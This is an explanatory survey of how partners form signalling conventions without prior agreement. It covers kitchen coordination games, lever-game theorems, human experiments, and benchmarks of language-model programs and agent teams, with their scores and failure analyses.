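A difference in role can determine which cook changes, provided both cooks draw the same conclusion from it. Different levels of patience or independent coin tosses also work, as they do in the lever games. Without any of these, two cooks who follow the same rule keep switching at the same time for the whole episode.

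Keeping a successful code matters just as much. Suppose both cooks toss coins after a wrong dish, but each also has a 10 percent chance of trying a different code after a correct one. A matched pair then stops matching after 18 percent of its correct dishes. In the long run, the codes match for only 74 percent of dishes, and the pair averages 9.4 points per dish instead of 20.

A wrong dish may also be an accident. B might pick up the wrong ingredient, or look at the counter before A has finished arranging the markers. If the cooks respond as though their codes clashed, a matched pair becomes mismatched with probability $r$, the same as the chance of repair. It then makes $1/r$ further wrong dishes on average. Since $r \times 1/r = 1$, each accident leads to one extra wrong dish on average, however readily the cooks change codes.

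The cooks can avoid this by taking their earlier successes into account. Until the pair gets a dish right, one mistake is a good reason to change. After that, a cook can wait for two mistakes in a row before changing, so that a single accident doesn't disrupt a working code.

Corrections are hard to recognise in the simplified game, where every dish has a new order. If A moves its marker from the top counter to the bottom one after a mistake, either the order or A's code may have changed. The two changes are equally likely to produce the move, so B learns nothing from it about A's code.

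The test-time kitchens avoid this problem because the order stays the same after a wrong dish, so B knows that the other soup must be right. The marker A shows just before that soup succeeds is then A's current name for it, whether A kept its code after the mistake or swapped it. In principle, B can therefore recover without knowing whether A adapts, as long as A keeps its code after the success. This is harder with three or more recipes, because one wrong dish no longer identifies the right soup.

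An agent can also act to find out what its partner can do. In another version of Biswas and colleagues' kitchen, each partner could make only some of the salads. The NestRL agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while it watched what its partner did. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. The agent often failed to use this information, though. When its ingredient didn't suit the partner, it switched to one that did in 61 percent of episodes, and only 21 percent of those episodes succeeded.

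### What no learner can guarantee

A partner can also adapt in ways that defeat any learner. In Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem on the endlessly repeated lever game, Alice knows the rewards but nothing about Bob's strategy. With ten levers, whatever algorithm she uses, there is a forgiving strategy for Bob that can make her score about 0.32 points less per round than she would by committing to the best lever.

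The proof divides algorithms according to whether Alice eventually settles on a lever. If she does, Bob first pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her only if she settled on the lever she was least likely to choose, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. With ten levers, Alice averages at most about 0.2 points per round, though she could have averaged 1 by committing to that lever.

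If Alice never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each lever. He pulls at random until that time has passed, then starts to match her. She has nearly always moved on by then, so she averages about 0.1 points, although she would have earned 1 by staying with any lever. An algorithm that sometimes settles and sometimes keeps exploring can do better against each of these Bobs, but one of them still causes a loss at least as large as the theorem states.

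These partners are unusual because Bob has to know Alice's algorithm in advance and gives up his own reward to frustrate her. If her algorithm mixes settling and exploring, his strategy may be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could do well with every forgiving Bob who is also a program.

The theorem also has little bearing on the cooks. With two levers the stated loss would be zero, so the theorem places no limit on the simplified game with two codes. A kitchen episode also ends after seven to ten dishes, whereas the theorem concerns averages over an endless game. Cooks still face a milder form of Alice's dilemma, since a cook that stops learning too soon may keep the wrong code and one that never stops will disrupt codes that work.

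Loftin and Oliehoek want a guarantee for partners who adapt rationally, and they suggest two ways to define rational adaptation. Bob might use a complicated strategy only if he expects it to earn more than a simpler one. If he is sure that Alice will always pull the same lever, he has no reason to plan to punish her for switching. Or he might reason only a limited number of levels deep, starting from partners who never adapt. NestRL trains agents in levels like these, but its experiments don't provide the guarantee Loftin and Oliehoek want.

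A newcomer can also fail to coordinate with a group whose members learn sensibly and cooperate well with one another, as Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*. Learning sensibly here means that each member does nearly as well as if it had always played the single best action against its partner's actual moves. The newcomer can fail because the group may begin each game with a set sequence of moves that serves as a handshake. If the handshake has five moves with four options each, a newcomer who guesses gets it right one time in 1,024. After a wrong handshake, the partner falls back on a cautious learning rule and may never reveal what it wants. The proof depends on the players having private payoffs, so it doesn't apply directly to cooks who share every reward.

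Loftin and colleagues solve this by letting the newcomer first watch members play with one another. From these games it learns to imitate a member during the opening, until the pair is cooperating well. It then commits to a single strategy and relies on its partner to adapt, so the two aren't both adapting at once. The number of games it must watch can grow exponentially with the length of the opening, but not with the length of the whole game, as it would if the newcomer imitated a member throughout.

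### How people build a code with a stranger

People sometimes create signals together without starting from a shared code. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) had ten pairs of strangers play a video game from separate sites. Each player moved a figure around four rooms and could see only the room it was in. The figures started each round in different rooms, and the pair won if both ended up in the same room after at most one move each. Pairs who guessed would win half the time.

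The players could draw on a pad, but their marks drifted down the screen and soon faded, so letters, numbers and most pictures were useless. Nine pairs reached the target score within three hours, taking 76 minutes on average, although one of these pairs needed repeated hints from the experimenter. In a later test, the other eight gained an average of 22.5 points in five minutes with the pad and lost 16.5 without it.

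Four of the eight pairs stopped playing early on and toured the rooms together, drawing a sign in each one. Both players could see which room they were in, so it was fairly clear what the sign stood for. These pairs took 32 minutes on average to reach the target, while the four that worked out their signs during play took 99. The pairs chose their own approach, so the faster ones may have been better at the game. Still, it makes sense that a sign is easier to learn when both partners already know what it refers to, as the cooks do after a wrong dish.

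The pair that failed never agreed on what its signs meant. One player used the same sign for the current room and the next one. The other tried many times to settle the meanings, but the first player ignored these attempts. After more than 160 minutes, the score was close to zero and the second player had begun to stop cooperating.

Galantucci's players knew that marks on the pad were probably messages. *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) removed that clue. In its Embodied Communication Game, each player moves a stick figure around a box of four squares, which are randomly coloured red, blue, green or yellow. Both players see both figures, but only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they stop on the same colour, and at least one colour always appears in both boxes. Players can signal only through the movements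 they use to get around, so a partner first has to realise that a movement is a signal at all.

Pairs played for about 40 minutes, and their final score was their longest run of points. Seven of the 12 pairs developed a way to communicate and had longest runs of between 14 and 83. The other five never got beyond 7. In five of the successful pairs, a movement became a signal in roughly these steps:

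1. Both players got into the habit of going straight to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it.
2. A player without red did something unexpected, such as moving back and forth or circling the box, to show that red was not available.
3. The partner noticed and chose another colour, despite having red.
4. After some misses, the players settled on the same second colour, such as blue.
5. The movement came to mean "blue" instead of "no red".
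6. The players then found it easy to agree on movements for the other colours.

In the two remaining successful pairs, one player invented a whole code and kept using it until the other worked it out, so only the second player adapted.

The habit of going to red helped because it made other behaviour stand out. Scott-Phillips and colleagues tested this with 12 more pairs, in a version of the game where the colour a pair had just scored on was never available to both players in the next round. The habit could then never earn two points in a row, and only two pairs developed a code. Across both versions, players in 17 pairs tried to signal with repeated movements. Their partners understood in all six pairs that had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that didn't. Pairs with a default colour may have been more attentive in general, but the second version supports the idea that the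 habit itself helped.

A code also needed a way for the partner to reply. A player who signalled blue could not know whether the partner had blue until the partner went there or signalled another colour. Successful pairs that began replying to each other earlier in the session tended to have longer runs.

The main result held up in a replication. Kouwenhoven, de Kleijn and colleagues (2022), in *Need for Structure and the Emergence of Communication*, ran the original game with 20 pairs, of whom 11 (55 percent) developed a reliable code, compared with 58 percent in the first experiment. Successful pairs again usually started with a default colour. Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, adds that the next step depended partly on luck. A player without the default colour often moved about at random. If the partner took this as a signal and both happened to stop on the same colour,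 they could link the movement to that colour from then on.

In the pairs that failed, at least one player typically stuck to a private code and ignored the other's movements. Some players noticed this and tried to adopt their partner's code, often without success. These pairs seem to have failed more because players stuck to their own codes than because both kept switching at the same time.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also gave the players a questionnaire about their need for structure. Pairs whose members differed more in their answers had longer runs, mainly because of differences in how they respond when structure is missing. One guess is that one partner kept doing the same thing while the other adjusted. The result comes from only 20 pairs and was barely statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated.

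*Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* reports that no communication emerged in a simulation of a task formally equivalent to one that people can solve. The paper attributes people's success to their ability to show that they are trying to communicate, which requires them to reason about each other's intentions and beliefs.

B can recognise a signal more easily in the Simple test-time kitchen, where the marker has no use in cooking, so B has good reason to think that A put it on the counter as a message. In the Wide kitchen, A may also signal by moving, and B has to tell whether A is signalling or just walking past. But whoever programs B can read the rules beforehand and see that A will need to signal, so the program can watch for messages from the first step.

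## Adaptive policies written as programs by language models

Training can find a learning rule only by trial and error, but a programmer who has read the rules of the kitchen can write one directly. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had language models write such rules as programs. In the test-time kitchens, these programs coordinated with strangers far better than any trained agents had.

### The experiment

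A coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run code, writes each program. The researchers used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each with its own company's models. The agent gets a template, a tool for playing test games, and a description of the rules, observations, actions and rewards. It has two hours to write the program, and it can't read the simulator's source code or search the internet. The researchers don't suggest a strategy, but they tell the agent that its program will play with independently written partners and shouldn't assume they share its conventions.

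The coding agent never meets those partners. Its official test games pair the program only with itself, so the scores can't reveal a clash between different codes. At the end, the agent submits the version it judges most likely to do well with strangers. The program then plays without further calls to the language model, so it can adapt to a partner only through the rules and private memory the model has given it.

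Each model wrote six programs per kitchen, in separate sessions with differently worded prompts. Every program has one part for cook A and one for cook B. Chirra and colleagues paired each cook A part with the cook B parts from the same model's five other sessions and ran 1,024 games for each of the 30 pairings.

### Scores with strangers

The table gives average points per episode in the two test-time kitchens.

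| Model | Simple: self-play | Simple: cross-play | Wide: self-play | Wide: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 214 | 202 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 149 | 95 | 188 | 178 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 111 | 53 | 102 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | 33 | 195 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 57 | 113 | 73 |
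| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 | 8 | 67 | 4 |

The best trained agents averaged 7 points in the Simple kitchen and 23 in the Wide one. A more demanding comparison is a cook who ignores all signals and tries one soup, then the other. At the pace of the best programs, that cook would earn about 60 points in the Simple kitchen and 75 in the Wide one. Several weaker models do not score well above both figures, but the four strongest do, so their cooks must be getting information from their partners.

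Programs that do well with strangers in one kitchen may do badly in the other. When paired with strangers, GPT-5.5's programs lost no points in the Wide kitchen but lost most of their points in the Simple one. Claude Opus 5's programs lost only 4 points in the Simple kitchen but 89 in the Wide one.

Programs by different models also worked together. Pairings among the four strongest models beat the best trained agents' cross-play scores in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens, although those agents' scores were low in the test-time kitchens. The best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, which come from competing companies.

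Chirra and colleagues then designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, whose solutions no model could have seen in training. They tested a slightly different set of models, and cross-play averages ranged from 45 to 69 points in Block Grid and from 59 to 77 in Pipeline Cook. Networks trained by self-play reached 90 points in Block Grid and 80 in Pipeline Cook with their own partners, but only 31 and 36 with others.

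The published programs for these kitchens deal mostly with dividing the work. One written by GPT-6 Astra leaves out ingredients its partner is already carrying when it works out what to fetch, and gives way in a narrow passage to a partner with a finished dish. One written by Claude Opus 5.5 checks the recipe again when its partner may have made a delivery out of sight. Results in the new kitchens are therefore stronger evidence against memorised solutions than for the ability to form a code.

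The programs also did well in Yokai, where two players secretly look at face-down cards and move them into groups of one colour. With nine cards and imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points in cross-play and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games. With sixteen cards, an ordinary self-play method had scored zero even with its own partner, while both models' programs averaged 8.0 with unfamiliar partners. When its partner looks at two cards and then moves them together, one Astra program treats them as probably the same colour until it can check.

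### What the programs do

In the simplest division of labour, one cook keeps a fixed code and the other learns it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program of this kind for the Wide kitchen. Cook A always signals by where it stands and which way it faces. Cook B weighs 17 explanations of A's behaviour. One is that A is sending no useful signal, and the others differ in which feature of A's behaviour matters and what each value of that feature means.

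If A's signal changes just after B delivers a soup, B infers that the order has probably changed, so the soup was right and the old signal stood for it. B then multiplies by 0.05 the weight of every explanation that gives the old signal the opposite meaning. Two opposite explanations that started with equal weight would end up at about 95 and 5 percent. A feature that has never changed around a delivery keeps its weight, because B has no evidence about it.

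In a GPT-6 Astra program for the Simple kitchen, A learns too. It keeps a table of what each marker position has led the cook to do, and gives each possible signal a cost:

- 0 to 3 if the signal has already produced the soup that A wants
- 10 or more if A doesn't know how the cook responds to it
- 100 or more if it has produced the wrong soup

A chooses the signal with the lowest penalty. Suppose it uses the top counter to request onion soup and the cook starts adding broccoli. The top counter's penalty as a request for onion soup is now at least 100, so A tries the bottom one. The next time A needs broccoli soup, it uses the top counter, because the cook responded to that signal with broccoli. If the cook does nothing for 32 steps, A marks the signal as unread and tries another. If the cook starts responding differently to a familiar signal, A clears the whole table.

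The cook in the same program treats a new marker pattern as a correction if food is already in the pot, more than 24 steps have passed since the last delivery, and the new pattern has settled. It then switches to the other soup.

This avoids the case where both cooks change codes at once and still disagree. In the example, A has moved its marker to the bottom counter and now expects the top counter to mean broccoli. The other cook sees the new marker while broccoli is in the pot, so it decides that the bottom counter means onion and the top one means broccoli, which matches A's code. It bases this new reading on the contents of the pot, which both cooks can see, instead of simply reversing its old one.

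Another Astra program for this kitchen does the same job with probabilities. Its A keeps a list of ways the cook might read the markers and updates it when the cook starts a dish. A picks the pattern with the highest expected score, counting the right soup as 1, the wrong soup as −1 and no response as −0.25. It doesn't change the markers while the pot is filling, because the cook might then mix the ingredients.

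Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a simpler sender for the Simple kitchen. It always signals the first recipe with a marker on the top counter. For the second, it starts with markers on the middle and bottom counters and can switch to either one alone. It switches if the pot stays empty for 20 steps despite a complete signal, or if the cook adds the wrong ingredient after the signal has been stable for 10 steps. It can switch up to four times per episode. Switching helps with a cook who doesn't recognise a two-marker signal. But if the cook insists that the top counter means the second recipe, the pair succeeds only if the cook learns, because the sender has no other way to signal the first.

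In one Fable 5.1 program for the Wide kitchen, if signalling fails, the cook offers an empty plate for the informed partner to fill. The cook delivers any dish that comes back and then offers another plate. If nobody takes the plate, the cook eventually picks it up again. The program also contains the partner's half of the exchange, but a stranger's program may not.

### How far the scores depend on adapting

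These programs can adapt, but that doesn't show how often they needed to. In the Simple kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored only 2 points less with strangers than with themselves, and the gaps for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were 4 and 6 points. Two programs that start with opposite codes and detect the mismatch after one wrong dish score about 40 points less than a pair that agreed from the start. If each program had picked its code at random, half of the pairings would have clashed and the average gap would have been about 20 points. Most pairs of strangers must therefore have started with compatible codes or resolved the mismatch before delivering a dish.

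Six programs that shared one fixed code would also produce this small gap. If none of the Fable 5.1 programs could adapt, a single clash among the 30 pairings would lower the average by about 12 points, so a gap of 2 would mean that all six had chosen compatible codes. This is possible, since two GPT-6 Astra programs and one Fable 5.1 program for the Simple kitchen appear to start from nearly the same code, with the top counter for the first recipe and the bottom counter, alone or with the middle one, for the second.

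The study has no test with reversed codes to separate the two explanations, but Fable 5.1's log from the Simple kitchen records something close to one. The model wrote several partners of its own and found that some couldn't read its two-marker signal, so it added a rule for switching signals when the cook seems confused. It also checked that half-speed partners didn't trigger harmful switches, and pairs with these partners earned about 102 points.

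The log also records failures. The policy remained incompatible with a partner whose signals depended on the number of markers, regardless of position. To limit the damage from partners who send no signal, Fable 5.1 allowed the cook to deliver at most two dishes blindly. This lowered the score with another of its test partners from 165 to 153. The official self-play score was 180 before and after the change, so the model couldn't have learned about the trade-off from it.

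### Refinement and the choice of objective

Chirra and colleagues also compared programs from three stages of writing. The model writes the first in one pass from a single long prompt. The second is the first attempt of a coding agent that can work with files but has not yet received any test results. The third is the agent's program after refinement. The table gives their cross-play scores.

| Model and kitchen | One pass | First attempt | After refinement |
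|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Simple | 26 | −6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Wide | 14 | −8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Simple | 69 | 101 | 155 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Wide | 101 | 147 | 202 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Simple | 119 | 153 | 155 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Wide | 185 | 36 | 177 |

Across three models and ten game settings, refined programs outperformed the first attempt in all 30 comparisons and the one-pass program in 25. Three of the five exceptions are in the test-time kitchens, where self-play results are least informative about how a program will do with strangers.

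GPT-6 Astra's first attempts in the Wide kitchen averaged 176 points when paired with copies of themselves and 36 when paired with one another. The programs could cook, so incompatible signals are the most likely cause of the lower score. Refinement recovered most of the lost points, but the refined programs did no better with unfamiliar partners than programs written in one pass (the difference between 177 and 185 is within the margin of error). The one-pass programs may have used the most obvious signaling code while the first attempts tried a more elaborate one, though the scores can't confirm this. Since the model can write a compatible program in one pass, testing doesn't explain all of its success.

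How well the programs work with strangers also depends on the instructions. When the researchers asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between that score and their score with strangers. When the researchers asked for good results with strangers, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with them.

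Ordinary self-play training cannot take such a request into account, which gives the programs an advantage over the networks they outscored. The request is also a small agreement in advance, because every language model wrote its program under the same instructions: partners may use other conventions, and the program should coordinate from what it can observe. Treutlein and colleagues' revised version of zero-shot coordination would allow this agreement, since it lets designers share high-level ideas but not code.

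### Familiarity with the benchmark

The text used to pretrain language models may have included descriptions of OvercookedV2. Chirra and colleagues tested for this by asking four models to name the game's six kitchens, draw them, and explain the coordination problem in each. Another language model graded the answers.

Both Claude models tested, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, named all six kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol named none. Astra also scored zero on the coordination problems, and no model drew a kitchen exactly. Yet Astra's programs beat every trained agent in cross-play, and Sol's programs came within 16 points of Fable 5.1's in the Wide kitchen.

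This makes it unlikely that the models were copying a known solution, especially given the results in the new kitchens. But models that know nothing about a benchmark can still share habits, such as listing the first item at the top, and their programs can coordinate through those habits. The test consisted of factual questions, so the models' answers would not have revealed such habits.

### Shared pretraining as a starting code

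Models trained on similar text may favor the same options. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions with no right answers, which researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players simply picked an option under one instruction and tried to match an unseen partner's choice under another. Aharon and colleagues measured the chance that two randomly chosen players agreed, adjusted for the number of options.

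The models agreed with one another more than people did when asked simply to pick, but people caught up when asked to coordinate, and they did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family agreed more because their answers varied less. Longer reasoning didn't help, and it sometimes ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a shuffled list. Aharon and colleagues mainly used open models older than those that wrote the kitchen programs, but their results suggest that models can match each other through uniform habits without reasoning well about a partner.

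Such habits are not always consistent. Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told older models playing the Cat-Dog game that their partner was an identical copy, even though a model with a settled idea of the natural code could have used this to score 10 every time. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier in about 75 percent of cases to about 5 percent. In the rest, it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

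Newer models are stronger, but the kitchen scores also show that coming from the same model is not enough for programs to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra's first attempts in the Wide kitchen mostly failed when paired with each other, as did GPT-5.5's finished programs in the Simple kitchen. Shared pretraining probably gives many pairs a compatible first guess, and adapting probably helps some of the others coordinate. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the two contributions.

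A common starting code is a legitimate advantage with partners who have it, and people also rely on shared expectations when they meet strangers. But the models' defaults may differ from people's expectations. Aharon and colleagues found that models tended to choose options in the middle on the Nottingham questions, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking models for the most culturally relevant option raised their agreement with each other to human levels or above, but they could agree that often and still choose different answers from people.

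No humans played in the test-time kitchens. Someone new to the game might leave a marker by accident, take more than 20 steps to notice a signal, or use the number of markers as the code. The Fable 5.1 sender would treat the slow partner as confused, and according to the model's log, its program couldn't handle a code based on the number of markers. High scores between programs by similar models are therefore weak evidence of how well either cook would do with such a partner.

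### Conventions agreed in advance

People who play the card game Hanabi often avoid the problem by learning a published set of conventions. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and hints are scarce, so players need to know what a hint implies beyond its literal content. In the H-group conventions, for example, a hint may mean that the partner should play a certain card or should not discard it.

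Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the written H-group Level 1 conventions and others only the rules of Hanabi. They then paired the resulting programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which hobbyists wrote to follow these conventions, and with two bots trained on records of human games. The maximum score is 25. Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to read conventions into hints, serves as a comparison.

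| Player | With the convention-following bot | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (best version with each bot) | 5.56 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with written conventions | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 17.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with written conventions | 19.98 | 17.87 |

The document raised Fable 5.1's score with the convention-following bot by more than 5 points, almost to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. This problem is much easier than the one in the test-time kitchens, because the program only has to apply a code correctly, and the partners don't have to discover one during play. GPT-5.6 Luna still failed at it, and its self-play score fell from 13.8 to 1.5 when it tried to write the conventions into its program.

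Fable 5.1's score without the document is further evidence that pretraining supplies conventions. The score was nearly three times as high as off-belief learning's, although nobody had told the model which conventions the bot used. In a separate test, the model scored 86 percent on recalling H-group conventions from memory. Its program gives extra weight to its reading of hints under these conventions, but reduces that weight after one hint leads to a failed play and removes it after two.

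The written conventions made little difference with the bots trained on human games. Fable 5.1's average fell by about a point and GPT-6 Astra's rose by about a point, and both changes could be due to chance. The bots trained on human games imitate human play, which may not follow one set of conventions closely.

The highest scores came from combining a program with training. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play and gave it an extra reward for choosing the move that the convention-following program would make. With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SP}}$ as the usual self-play loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ as a penalty for departing from the program's moves, the training minimises

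$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SP}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

The program steers the network towards one set of conventions, and the network learns through self-play to use them well over a long game. When GPT-6 Astra's programs guided the networks, they averaged 21.97 points with the convention-following bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games. The networks scored 24.14 with one another, compared with 21.11 for the programs alone. The researchers did not try this combination in the test-time kitchens, where the program would have to guide the network towards a way of learning codes instead of a particular code.

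## Language-model agents that form protocols as they act

A program written before play can adapt only in ways its author planned for. A language model can choose each action after reading what has happened so far, and can change its approach when a partner does something unexpected.

Such agents have to invent a code, such as "thumbs up means the red wire", and get their partners to understand it. They also have to keep using it in the same way as the task changes and act on the messages they receive, which a team can fail to do even after establishing a code.

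### Learning a code over ten rounds

Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from late 2025, choose every action in the ten-round lever game, with each model paired with a copy of itself. In each round, Alice can signal the correct lever to Bob or give up 5 points to reveal it. The table gives average totals over 50 games. Revealing the lever every round earns a total of 50 points.

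| Version of the game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 82.7 |
| Randomly connected buttons | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary, with shared principles | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Randomly connected buttons, with shared principles | 49.6 | 49.9 |

A pair that has to discover its code averages about 90 points. Grok scored 95.8, so its two copies probably often started with the same code. They couldn't do this in the version with randomly connected buttons, where no label suggests a code to both players. Both models still scored far above 50 in that version, so most pairs must have learned a code from the results and kept using it. But 8 percent of Grok's games and 14 percent of GPT-5.2's ended below 50 points.

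Under the shared principles, players had to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace. This worked in the one-round Cat-Dog game, where both models began removing the barrier every time. Grok's average rose from −0.75 to 5 and GPT-5.2's from 4.5 to 5. In the ten-round games, the principles ruled out the codes that the players needed, so the players revealed the lever almost every round. Hayler and colleagues leave open how to discourage arbitrary codes only where players can't test and learn them.

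The researchers also had five models of that generation write programs for these games in one pass. Programs by different models averaged only 25 points in the ordinary version but 51 in the supposedly harder one, probably because the labels led them to adopt conflicting codes. One program by Grok matched shapes to levers in the order the instructions listed them, while one by Gemini 3 Pro used alphabetical order and arrived at the opposite code. The Grok program also ignored the history, so it could not correct the mismatch.

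When the buttons were randomly connected, the programs had to learn, but they used different methods. Gemini's Alice signals the correct lever from the first round, and Gemini's Bob compares the shapes with the results. Grok's Alice spends two rounds pressing the buttons in a fixed order, whatever the lever, to show Bob which shape belongs to which button. If Grok's Alice plays with Gemini's Bob, he takes her first press as a message about the lever and may learn the code backwards.

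### Three agents with different senses

Li, An and Du (2026), in *Sanzaru*, published a benchmark in October 2026 in which three agents have to defuse a bomb by cutting the right wires:

- **Deaf** sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but hears nothing.
- **Mute** has the manual and hears the others, but can only gesture.
- **Blind** can cut the wires, hear and speak, but sees nothing.

In the simplest puzzle, Deaf tells Mute the colour of a light, Mute looks up which wire to cut and gestures the answer to Deaf, and Deaf tells Blind. The gestures come from a set of 42 hand symbols with no assigned meanings. Deaf can define a code aloud in plain English, which the cooks in the test-time kitchens can't do. But Mute can't ask questions aloud, and Deaf can't hear a code that Blind proposes.

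The benchmark has 120 puzzles in seven families, each of which adds a different difficulty to the basic task. The success rates below are averages over the seven models.

| Family | Added difficulty | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 65% |
| Carving | The team must describe a mark that has no common name | 45% |
| Flashing Light | The light keeps changing, and the cut must fit its colour at that moment | 26% |
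| Flashback | The light flashes a sequence that later drops out of the agents' records | 29% |
| Shuffle Wires | The remaining wires change places after each correct cut | 71% |
| Haystack | Irrelevant details surround the useful ones | 45% |
| Bait | Text on the bomb contradicts the manual | 65% |

Each model played all three roles in 216 games, with a separate record of the conversation for each role. Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for three models to save money.

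| Model | Extended reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | On | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | On | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | On | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | On | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 29% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | Off | 20% |

Most of the difficulty comes from dividing the task. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent that had all the information and could cut the wires itself solved 90 percent of the puzzles, while a team of three Luna agents solved 41 percent of the same puzzles. On the easier Flashback puzzles, however, the single agent did no better than the team, because it also lost count of the flashes.

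### How the teams failed

The teams lost 771 games. Three copies of Claude Opus 5 independently judged the main cause of each loss, a fourth settled their disagreements, and a person reviewed nearly all the disputed cases. They attributed about 60 percent of the losses to communication, 25 percent to reasoning, and the rest to acting too late or too early.

In 83 of the lost games, an agent had the correct instruction for at least two of its turns but kept asking for confirmation until time ran out. Only 26 losses came from acting before the team had an answer.

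Agents also sent messages that the recipient could not perceive, such as speech to Deaf or gestures to Blind, even though their instructions explained who could see and hear what. This happened in 19 percent of losses and 11 percent of wins; a team can usually recover from one wasted message.

In 74 percent of losses, an agent acted on a guess about what a symbol meant or passed the guess on as fact. Li and colleagues did not look for guesses in the games teams won, so this figure can't show how much guessing hurt. Guessing sometimes helped. In one game, Mute used 50 gestures to send three colours in Morse code, which the agents had not agreed to use. Deaf recognised the code, and the team won in three rounds.

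In another game, Mute invented an efficient code that sent the manual's whole table in 21 gestures, with the number of repeated symbols standing for colours. Mute never explained the code. Deaf took the counts to be positions in a grid of letters, read the message as "THE", and kept asking for more letters until time ran out.

### Inventing a code and sustaining it

The weakest teams often had no code. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, communication failures caused about three quarters of the losses, mostly because nobody had given the gestures a meaning. Gemini 3.8 Flash teams could usually set up a working code. Communication failures caused 30 percent of their losses, and errors such as deducing the wrong wire caused 60 percent, though these percentages are rough because Gemini lost only 30 games.

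Agents may agree on a code but leave important details open. One GLM-5.3 Flash team agreed to spell words by giving each letter's row and column in a grid. Mute then sent 138 gestures with separators between the letters, but Deaf did not know how to interpret them. Deaf could read "TELLBLIN", apparently the start of "tell Blind", but the rest was gibberish. The team recovered because Deaf could go back to a simpler code, asking yes-or-no questions, and they defused the bomb in round six.

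Simple codes can be too slow, however. A GPT-5.6 Terra team used one gesture for yes and another for no, and Deaf asked about one wire per round. Every message got through, but the team ran out of time on a bomb with five wires. Slow codes like this caused 18 losses.

Once a team has a working code, it should be able to reuse it for later cuts. Teams succeeded in 79 percent of the simplest one-cut games and 52 percent of those that needed five cuts. If each cut had an independent 79 percent chance of success, teams would succeed in only 31 percent of five-cut games, so Li and colleagues conclude that teams reuse their codes. But part of the gap between 31 and 52 percent comes from averaging strong and weak models together. Doing the same calculation for each model and then averaging gives 44 percent. The remaining 8-point gap is weak evidence of reuse, because each model played only nine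 games of each puzzle type.

Telling a team how to set up its code did not help either. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 41 percent of games with no advice or with vague hints. The success rate fell to 30 percent with more specific advice and 21 percent with a procedure that told Deaf to define a code before anyone did anything else. Compared with no advice, that procedure led to fewer wrong cuts but doubled the number of games in which the team ran out of time. Other models might make better use of the advice.

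The three agents in each team were copies of one model, so these results don't show how well different models would coordinate. Li and colleagues expect mixed teams to find it harder to agree on a code because each model may tend towards a different one.

### Why open conversation does not remove the problem

Agents that can talk freely may still fail to agree on a protocol before they start, because they can misunderstand words and numbers. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on mazes six squares wide. Two copies of a model each saw about half of the map, talked without a set format, and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when one agent had both halves.

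In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as (row, column) and the other as (column, row). The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in both systems, so neither agent noticed. The second agent then reported a wall at (1, 2), where the first had reported a clear path. This contradiction could have revealed the misunderstanding, but the first agent accepted the wall and suggested another route.

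Teams did much better when a stronger model took the first few turns before handing over to a weaker one. This fits the idea that a weaker model can sustain a protocol it could not have set up itself, although the stronger model may also have found part of the route.

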